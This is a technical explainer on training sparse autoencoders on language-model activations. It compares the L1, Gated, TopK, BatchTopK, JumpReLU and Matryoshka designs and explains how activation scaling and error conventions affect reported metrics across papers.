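# Sparse dictionary learning on language-model activations, and how to compare dictionaries across papers

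## What sparse autoencoders are and how they became a standard tool

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It learns a large set of directions, called its dictionary, and approximates each vector of numbers from inside the larger network as a weighted sum of a few of them. The general technique, sparse dictionary learning, is older than language models. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. If they do, the few directions active on a word give a readable but incomplete account of what the model represents there.

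### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. In each of its layers, an attention block moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The numbers these parts compute are the model's activations.

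A transformer's layers pass information through one running vector per token, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but far more neurons write to it. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

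The simplest way to read an activation vector is one coordinate at a time. In an MLP, each coordinate is the output of one neuron. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The coordinates of the residual stream are even less promising, because they have no special status. Rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

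### Superposition

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction in the activation space. A feature in this sense is a property that the model itself represents, for instance that the current text is in Korean. As an equation, an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ coordinates is

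$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathbf{g}_j, \qquad m > d,$$

where $\mathbf{g}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is the strength with which it is present. The sum is sparse: for any one token, nearly all the $a_j$ are zero.

A space of $d$ dimensions holds only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$, so a large space has room for many more features than dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, a feature that is present looks like the faint presence of several others. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because they seldom occur together.

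In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

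This demonstrates that superposition can occur. The researchers called it "very unclear" how far the result carries over to real language models. They also struggled to define a feature. They considered any function of the input, then any property that humans can understand, and provisionally settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular. So nobody has a list of the directions $\mathbf{g}_j$ or an agreed test for what belongs on it.

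### The basic autoencoder

If the hypothesis is roughly right, finding the $\mathbf{g}_j$ from a large sample of activations is a dictionary learning problem. The basic SAE tackles it with two linear maps and one nonlinearity. Bricken and colleagues used the following form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, later took as their baseline:

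$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

The encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer vector $\mathbf{z}$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ exactly zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the entries of $\mathbf{z}$ times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks, and it encourages the autoencoder to use few nonzero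 entries. Researchers really want to keep L0 low, which is the average number of nonzero entries per token, but a count does not change smoothly, so gradient-based training cannot minimize it directly.

Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$, together with its encoder weights and its decoder direction, is a latent. Many papers also call these units features, but Gao and colleagues write "latent". The separate word is useful because a latent is an SAE's estimate of a feature in the language model. The estimate can blend two features, capture only part of one, or correspond to nothing in the model.

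An example small enough to do by hand has a 2-dimensional activation, $\mathbf{x} = (3, 4)$, and four latents. Its $\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$ is zero, and its encoder uses the same four directions as its decoder.

| Latent | Direction | Direction · **x** | Encoder bias | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 4 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | −1 | 4 |
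| 4 | (−1, 0) | −3 | −1 | 0 |

Only latent 3 is active, so the reconstruction is 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2). It misses $\mathbf{x}$ by (0.6, 0.8), a squared error of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. With $\lambda = 2$ the penalty is 2 × 4 = 8 and the loss is 9.

Other codes would have reconstructed $\mathbf{x}$ perfectly. Latents 1 and 2 with values 3 and 4 give a loss of 2 × 7 = 14, and latent 3 alone with the value 5 gives a loss of 10. The penalty therefore favours one latent over two, as intended. It also favours the value 4 over the correct value 5, which is undesirable. Gao and colleagues count this shrinkage among the flaws of the L1 penalty, and it is one reason later designs use other sparsity rules.

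The penalty also has a loophole, because a network could make every entry of $\mathbf{z}$ tiny and every decoder direction long, leaving the reconstruction unchanged and the penalty close to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by fixing every direction at length one, as in the table above.

Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for dictionary learning but chose the autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm could recover information from the activations that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at extracting features from superposition. Training uses only activations, without labels or information about the model's later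 computation, so researchers can test a latent afterwards by changing its value and observing the model's output.

### From 2023 to 2024

Sparse dictionary learning and autoencoders were both well established before anyone applied them to language models. Cunningham and colleagues trace sparse dictionary learning to Olshausen and Field (1997). Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, cite autoencoders from 2011 and 2014 that learned edges and similar patterns from images. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to all the residual stream layers of a language model at once.

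Two papers in the autumn of 2023 drew wider attention to SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). They had a language model write a description of each latent and then use the description to predict where the latent would be active. By this measure, the latents were easier to describe on average than single coordinates, random directions, or the output of two classical methods, principal and independent component analysis. But independent component analysis did about as well by layer 4, and the SAE offered minimal improvement in the final layer.

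Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer rather than its residual stream. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents closely. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those where its value is above 5. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in this way, and the neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. They picked such examples because they are easy to check, so the Arabic latent shows that latents this specific exist but is little evidence of how specific a typical latent is.

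Until 2024, it was unclear whether the method would scale from a one-layer model to a commercial one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They found latents for famous people, cities and bugs in code. Many of these latents respond to the same idea across languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, followed with a 16-million-latent SAE trained on 40 billion tokens from the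 residual stream of GPT-4, and reduced the share of dead latents to 7%.

### How widely researchers use SAEs now

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, searched the literature up to October 2026 and kept 138 of 194 candidate studies. Of these, 1 dates from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026. They warn against reading these figures as a growth curve, because a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts under 2025. Still, two papers on small models introduced sparse autoencoders to most of the field only three years ago, and there is now enough work on them to need surveys.

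The largest group, 33 studies, concerns methods for working with latents, and another 28 concern dictionary design. The rest apply SAEs: 20 to circuits and reasoning, 17 to safety and alignment, 12 to knowledge and retrieval, and 8 each to linguistic structure and text analysis. Speech and multimodal work accounts for 12 studies, 11 of them from 2026. Many of the applied studies use a dictionary that someone else trained, which released suites such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope have made easy. Popularity is weak evidence of usefulness, and simpler methods have matched or beaten SAEs in some comparisons. The survey covers only published research, so it doesn't show how heavily AI companies rely on SAEs internally.

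### Judging a dictionary without the true features

Researchers can count how many features a dictionary finds in artificial data because they planted the features themselves. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues with 128 planted features. Raising the number of latents that one type of SAE could use per input from 20 to 50 reduced the share of features it recovered from 98.4% to 23.4%.

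Nobody knows the correct dictionary for a language model, so researchers use proxy metrics, measurable scores that they hope track true quality. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single good metric and found none satisfactory. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together, but it did not generally agree with how interpretable the latents seemed. They ended up combining manual inspection, the number of live latents and how often they fire, the reconstruction error, and experience from toy models. Templeton and colleagues said that they lacked a gold standard and used the training loss, with $\lambda$ set to 5. That value is meaningful only given how they scaled the activations beforehand. Cunningham and colleagues relied heavily on automated descriptions.

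Gao and colleagues rejected reconstruction error as a final goal, since an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal no structure. They proposed four other metrics. To test their GPT-4 SAE, they replaced the model's residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a scale where zeroing the residual stream counts as 0% and the unaltered model as 100%, the altered model scored 98.2%. Yet it predicted text only as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The first figure is so high because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. A reader who saw the two figures in separate papers would have no reason to suspect that they describe the same SAE.

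## Training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream

A typical research-scale SAE takes about half a day to train on a single graphics processor. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google with 26 layers. The residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and each SAE had 73,728 latents, or 32 per dimension, for a total of about 340 million weights. Training on 500 million tokens of web text took about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100.

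### From text to activations

The first step is to choose a model and a point in its residual stream at which to read activations. Gao and colleagues chose a point five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and layer 8 in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They reasoned that a late layer should contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. A layer number alone is ambiguous because the stream has different values before and after the layer adds its output.

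The language model then processes text in chunks, and the training program records one vector per token at the chosen site. The model's weights stay fixed. The length of a chunk, or context, limits what a latent can learn to respond to. Korznikov and colleagues used 512 tokens. Gao and colleagues used only 64, which they concede may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behavior. According to *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Decode Research's guide to the open-source library SAELens, longer contexts give better SAEs but slow training.

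Saving all the activations of the Gemma run would take about 2.3 terabytes at two bytes per number. Researchers who have the disk space often save them, because they can then train many SAEs without running the language model again. Others generate activations during training.

Either way, the program has to mix the activations. Neighbouring tokens come from the same text and tend to have similar activations, so a batch of consecutive tokens would be a narrow sample. The program usually keeps activations from many texts in a buffer and draws random batches from it. Korznikov and colleagues give their batch size as 4,098 tokens, which means about 122,000 training steps. Most programs also multiply the activations by a constant first, which affects what several settings and scores mean.

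### Initialisation and optimisation

Gao and colleagues start with random decoder directions of length one and point each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder. Stevens's 2025 practical notes, *Training SAEs*, describe an alternative in which each latent starts from a blend of a random vector and a real activation with the mean subtracted. Activations cluster in some regions of the space, so these latents begin closer to the data.

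At each step the program encodes a batch, decodes it, computes the loss and adjusts the weights, nearly always with the Adam optimiser or a variant of it. Many programs then rescale every decoder direction to length one. Learning-rate schedules vary more than optimisers do. Stevens notes that Anthropic reduced the rate to zero over the last 20% of training, while OpenAI kept it constant.

Wider SAEs need longer training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6, so doubling the width takes about 1.5 times as many tokens. If two SAEs of different widths are trained on the same number of tokens, the wider one will therefore be further from convergence. Gao and colleagues lacked the resources to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence.

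Reconstruction quality is a poor indicator of whether a dictionary has converged. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' runs, explained variance was 0.80 after 5% of the training steps and 0.86 at the end. At the 5% point, most decoder directions had barely moved from their random initialization.

### L1 with ReLU, and why it shrinks activations

The sparsity rules all begin with the encoder's raw output, one number per latent, called the pre-activations:

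$$\mathbf{u} = W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$$

The oldest rule is that of the basic autoencoder, $\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{u})$ with an L1 penalty. Suppose that one feature is present with strength $a$, and that one latent has exactly the right direction, with length one. Its contribution to the loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z,$$

which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. That is why the penalty favoured 4 over the correct value 5 in the earlier worked example, where $\lambda$ was 2. At the same $\lambda$, a feature of strength 2 gets half its true value, and one of strength 1 or less disappears. The penalty subtracts the same amount from strong and weak features, so weak ones suffer most in proportion.

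Gao and colleagues measured this shrinkage in trained SAEs by keeping the set of active latents fixed and adjusting only their values to get the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the values rose on average, as expected if the L1 penalty had pushed them too low. But the correction closed only part of the gap to TopK, the design they preferred, so an SAE trained with the L1 penalty may also have learned worse directions.

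### Gated SAEs

An encoder decides which latents are active and also how strongly. Only the first decision needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the two jobs:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{1}[\mathbf{u}^{\text{gate}} > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{u}^{\text{mag}})$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{u}^{\text{gate}}) \rVert_1 + \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{u}^{\text{gate}})) \rVert_2^2$$

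The gate $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is one where its condition holds and zero elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The two sets of pre-activations share encoder directions and differ only in scale and bias. Because the gate is either one or zero, it gives no gradient, so the third term trains it indirectly by penalizing the error in reconstructing $\mathbf{x}$ from the gate's pre-activations. That reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so this term does not update the dictionary.

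The reconstructions of L1 SAEs were systematically too short, and more so at higher $\lambda$, while those of Gated SAEs had about the right length. Each training step of a Gated SAE takes 50% more computation, so the L1 SAEs had 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. Total training time increases by less than 50%, because much of it is spent generating or loading activations.

### TopK and BatchTopK

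TopK SAEs drop the penalty altogether. Gao and colleagues keep the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and set the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2$$

This loss does not push the surviving values toward zero. The researcher also gets the desired sparsity without searching over $\lambda$. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, regardless of how much information its activation carries. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to constrain only the average number of latents per token.

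Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, did this by pooling the budget. For a batch of $n$ tokens, where $u_{ij}$ is the pre-activation of latent $j$ on token $i$,

$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases} u_{ij} & \text{if } u_{ij} \text{ is among the } nk \text{ largest in the batch} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A trained BatchTopK SAE activated a single latent on some tokens, mostly the marker at the start of a text, and more than 80 on others. At equal average L0, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did.

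### JumpReLU

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero:

$$z_i = u_i \, H(u_i - \theta_i), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_0$$

Here $H$ is one for positive inputs and zero for negative ones, and $\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. The penalty depends only on this count, so each active latent adds the same amount whether its value is large or small, and the penalty causes no shrinkage.

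The difficulty is to train the thresholds. On any one token, a tiny change in $\theta_i$ almost always leaves the count as it was, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Averaged over many tokens, though, raising $\theta_i$ switches the latent off wherever $u_i$ was just above it. The gradient of the average loss is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid u_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i),$$

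where $I_i$ is the reconstruction error added by switching the latent off at its threshold, $\lambda$ is the penalty saved, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often pre-activations fall there. If the latent is worth more than $\lambda$ at its threshold, training lowers the threshold, and otherwise raises it. The researchers estimate this gradient from tokens whose pre-activations lie within a narrow window around $\theta_i$. A window of 0.001 worked well for them, but only on activations scaled to a mean square of 1.

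One can think of $\lambda$ as the penalty for each active latent. The researcher sets this penalty directly with JumpReLU, and L0 depends on it, whereas with BatchTopK the penalty is implied by the researcher's choice of L0. *Priors in Time* (2025) gives a similar derivation, in which TopK has a separate penalty for each token and BatchTopK has one for the whole batch.

Reaching a particular L0 with a sparsity penalty takes trial and error. For JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues used penalty coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 to target L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. On Gemma 2 2B they used 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001. They also note that *Jumping Ahead* compared whichever SAEs came closest to the desired sparsity, and that some of these differed significantly in L0.

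The name JumpReLU does not specify the loss either, since SAELens offers both the original penalty and a smoother version from Anthropic. Decode Research recommends training on at least 2 billion tokens with the original penalty. Some set-ups may need fewer, since Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE on 500 million tokens and it matched their BatchTopK SAE's explained variance of 0.852.

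### Matryoshka SAEs

A sparsity rule can favor the wrong latents. Suppose one latent responds to female names and another only to "Lily". If the "Lily" latent's direction also includes the general meaning, activating it alone on the word "Lily" is sparser than activating both. The general latent then tends to respond to all female names except Lily. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it can get worse as dictionaries grow.

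Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed it by changing the reconstruction term. They choose a series of increasing sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last being the full width, and require the first $m$ latents to reconstruct the activation on their own for every $m$ in the series:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}} \big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \big(W^{\text{dec}}_{1:m}\, \mathbf{z}_{1:m} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}\big) \big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

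The last term revives unused latents. In a Matryoshka SAE, early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so they tend to learn general features and keep responding to special cases. In an artificial dataset with planted parent and child features, an ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped activating when a child was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed active. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse, but one can explain less variance than a plain SAE without being a worse dictionary, because its training objective is harder.

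Matryoshka training still needs a rule for choosing the active latents. The paper used BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B and plain ReLU in the artificial experiment.

| Rule | Researcher sets | Average L0 in training | Active latents on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | $\lambda$ | results from $\lambda$ | varies |
| Gated | $\lambda$ | results from $\lambda$ | varies |
| TopK | $k$ | $k$ | $k$ |
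| BatchTopK | $k$ | $k$ | varies |
| JumpReLU | $\lambda$ | results from $\lambda$ | varies |
| Matryoshka with BatchTopK | $k$ and the nested sizes | $k$ | varies |

Decode Research now labels the first three designs "legacy" and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most purposes.

### Dead latents

A latent that is zero on every token in a batch has no effect on the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error gives no gradient for its weights. A latent that stays at zero therefore can't recover, and is called dead. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when no countermeasures were used. When that many die, the dictionary is effectively much smaller than its stated width, its reconstructions are worse, and much of the computation is wasted.

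Resampling, the older remedy, gives dead latents new starting weights at intervals during training. Gao and colleagues did this four times per run for their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small. For their own SAEs they relied on two other measures, starting each latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction and adding an auxiliary loss. The auxiliary loss takes the error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ left over by the live latents and asks the dead ones to reconstruct it:

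$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert \mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}} \rVert_2^2$$

The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ uses only the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512. The program adds this loss to the main one with a weight of about 1/32, which gives dead latents a gradient again and increases computation by roughly 10%. Based on experiments on GPT-2 small, they attribute most of the improvement to the combination of the two measures.

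For SAEs with an L1 penalty, raising the penalty gradually at the start of training also helps, and changing the penalty itself can too. *Jumping Ahead* stopped fixing the length of each latent's decoder direction at one and instead multiplied the latent's penalty by that length, after which its Gated SAEs no longer needed resampling.

Korznikov and colleagues report that 0.1% of latents were dead in their fully trained SAEs, or about 74 of the 73,728. They counted a latent as dead if it was active on fewer than one token in a million. Gao and colleagues require it to be inactive for 10 million tokens, so a latent that is active once every 3 million tokens is dead only by the first definition. A low share of dead latents is weak evidence of a good dictionary, because only 0.5% were dead when Korznikov and colleagues fixed all the decoder directions at random values.

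### Thresholds at inference

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs run the same way after training as during it. BatchTopK SAEs need a different rule, because whether a latent is active on one token would otherwise depend on the other tokens in the batch, and the same sentence could be encoded differently in different batches. After training, they use a single fixed threshold $\theta$ for all latents. SAELens saves them as JumpReLU SAEs, so a downloaded SAE labeled JumpReLU may have been trained with BatchTopK.

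Bussmann and colleagues set $\theta$ to the average, over many batches, of the smallest positive value kept in each batch. In an example with $k = 2$, tokens A and B form one batch and tokens C and D form another. The program keeps the four largest pre-activations in each batch.

| Token | Pre-activations | Active in training | Active with θ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 6, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
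| C | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 |

The smallest surviving values are 3 and 4, so $\theta$ is 3.5. L0 was exactly 2 in training but is 1.75 at inference, where it depends on the text. It would average 3 if every token resembled A and 0 if every token resembled B, whereas BatchTopK would keep it at 2 in both cases. An SAE trained on web pages can therefore have a different L0 on code or chat, even with the same $k$.

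Other researchers choose the threshold differently. The Matryoshka paper calibrates it on training data so that the average L0 stays at the intended value. This would remove the discrepancy in the example but not the dependence on the text. Stevens keeps a running average of the smallest surviving value during training. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also describes estimating the threshold from training-time statistics.

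The L0 reported for a BatchTopK SAE may be the $k$ chosen before training or an average measured with the inference threshold. If the reconstruction score was measured with the threshold, the L0 reported with it should be too. Bussmann and colleagues label their BatchTopK results by $k$ and do not say how much the L0 at inference differs from $k$.

### What a reader must know before comparing two runs

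Two published sets of BatchTopK SAEs were trained on the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, using OpenWebText. They differ in nearly everything else, so these details don't fully describe either set.

| Choice | Bussmann and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 16,384 | 73,728 |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Context length | up to 128 | 512 |
| Optimiser, learning rate | Adam, 0.0003 | AdamW, 0.0002 |
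| Target L0 | 16, 32 and 64 | 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320 |

The target L0 values don't overlap at all. Even if they did, the wider SAE would have more directions to choose from for each token, which makes a good reconstruction easier. To know whether a difference between two scores comes from the method under study, a reader needs the following for both runs:

- the language model, the layer, and whether the stream was read before or after that layer's output;
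- the training text, the context length, the number of tokens, and the treatment of special tokens such as the start marker;
- the scaling and centring of the activations, and any constraint on the length of decoder directions;
- the width, the share of dead latents, and the definition of dead;
- the sparsity rule with its $k$ or $\lambda$, the exact form of the penalty, and the nested sizes of a Matryoshka SAE;
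- the initialisation, optimiser, batch size, learning-rate schedule, remedy for dead latents, and seed;
- the method for setting any inference threshold, and the L0 measured with that threshold on the evaluation text.

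## How activation scale changes the reported numbers

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the norm, or length, of activation vectors can vary by orders of magnitude between a model's layers and sites. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the norm is about 149, according to the Neuronpedia page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. Most training programs therefore rescale the activations. If the training settings are adjusted for scale, SAEs trained at two different scales can learn the same dictionary, but their sparsity coefficients, errors, thresholds and latent values will all differ.

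### Multiplying the activations by a constant

Take an SAE that reconstructs $\mathbf{x}$ as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ with latent values $\mathbf{z}$, and multiply every activation by $a$. If the encoder and decoder weights stay as they are and the biases grow by a factor of $a$, then the pre-activations, the latent values and the reconstruction all grow by $a$ too. The same latents are active on every token. With an L1 penalty, the loss becomes

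$$\lVert a\mathbf{x} - a\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda' \lVert a\mathbf{z} \rVert_1 = a^2\Big(\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda'}{a} \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1\Big).$$

The factor $a^2$ in front doesn't change which solution is best. The bracket equals the original loss when $\lambda' = a\lambda$, so activations that are $a$ times longer need an L1 coefficient $a$ times larger.

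An L0 penalty counts active latents, and the count stays the same when their values grow:

$$\lVert a\mathbf{x} - a\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda' \lVert a\mathbf{z} \rVert_0 = a^2\Big(\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda'}{a^2} \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_0\Big).$$

Here the coefficient has to grow by a factor of $a^2$. JumpReLU thresholds, and the windows around them used to estimate gradients during training, have to grow by a factor of $a$ because the pre-activations do. The $k$ of a TopK SAE stays the same, since multiplying all the pre-activations by a positive constant doesn't change their order.

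In the worked example from the first section, the activation was (3, 4), $\lambda$ was 2, and the L1 penalty lowered a latent's value from the correct 5 to 4, a reduction of 20%. Multiplying the activation by ten raises the correct value to 50. With $\lambda = 20$, the penalty lowers it to 40, again a reduction of 20%. With $\lambda$ left at 2, the penalty lowers it to 49, a reduction of only 2%.

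Stevens recommends scaling activations to an average norm of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is their dimension, so that $k$ means the same thing across model sizes. The derivation doesn't support that reason, because TopK selects the same latents at any scale. There are still good optimisation reasons to scale a TopK SAE's inputs.

Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so multiplying the loss by $a^2$ barely changes the length of its steps. This doesn't harm the encoder and decoder weights, which have the same target values at both scales, but biases and thresholds have to move $a$ times as far in steps of the same length. With $a = 48$, a bias that would have reached its target in 100 steps needs about 4,800 at the same learning rate. Starting values also matter. Lieberum and colleagues start every threshold at 0.001, which is 48 times lower relative to the activations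 if the activations are 48 times longer. The rescaling rules therefore preserve the best solution but don't guarantee that two training runs will get equally close to it.

### Summing or averaging the squared error

The squared error in these formulas is a sum over the $d$ coordinates of the activation. Some programs average over the coordinates instead, which divides the error by $d$, so every penalty coefficient has to be divided by $d$ as well. The term "mean squared error" (MSE) doesn't reliably indicate which version a paper used, since Gao and colleagues use it for the sum.

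Gemma-2-2B has $d = 2304$, so $\sqrt{d} = 48$. The coefficients below are invented, but all three rows describe the same trade-off between error and sparsity.

| Mean squared norm of the activations | Squared error | L1 coefficient | L0 coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | summed | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 2,304 | summed | 4.8 | 2.304 |
| 2,304 | averaged | about 0.0021 | 0.001 |

A reader who compared the L1 coefficients without knowing each paper's conventions would conclude that one SAE had a penalty more than 2,000 times stronger than another. The L0 coefficient stays the same, because rescaling multiplies it by 2,304 and averaging divides it by the same factor. Papers that use different conventions can therefore report equal coefficients, and in this one case the equal coefficients do reflect equally strong penalties.

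Reported errors vary even more. Neuronpedia lists an MSE of 1.54 for its layer 12 SAE. The excerpted statistics don't name the version, but one can work it out from the input norm of 149, the output norm of 138 and the cosine similarity of 0.92 between input and output. These imply a summed error of roughly 3,400, or about 1.5 per dimension, so 1.54 must be an average. Treating every token as having a norm of 149, the same reconstruction has six possible errors:

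| Norm of the activations | Summed error | Averaged error |
|---|---|---|
| 149 (unscaled) | 3,548 | 1.54 |
| 48 | 368 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.00007 |

Dividing the error by that of a simple baseline cancels the effects of activation scale and dimension. Gao and colleagues divide by the error of always predicting the mean activation, and explained variance normalizes the error in the same way.

### The conventions in use

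Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe multiplying the whole dataset by a single constant, chosen so that the average activation norm is $\sqrt{d}$. This scaling is meant to make $\lambda$ values comparable across transformers of different sizes. The squared error is a sum, and the suggested default for $\lambda$ is 5. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) keep this scale but replace the L1 penalty with one based on tanh.

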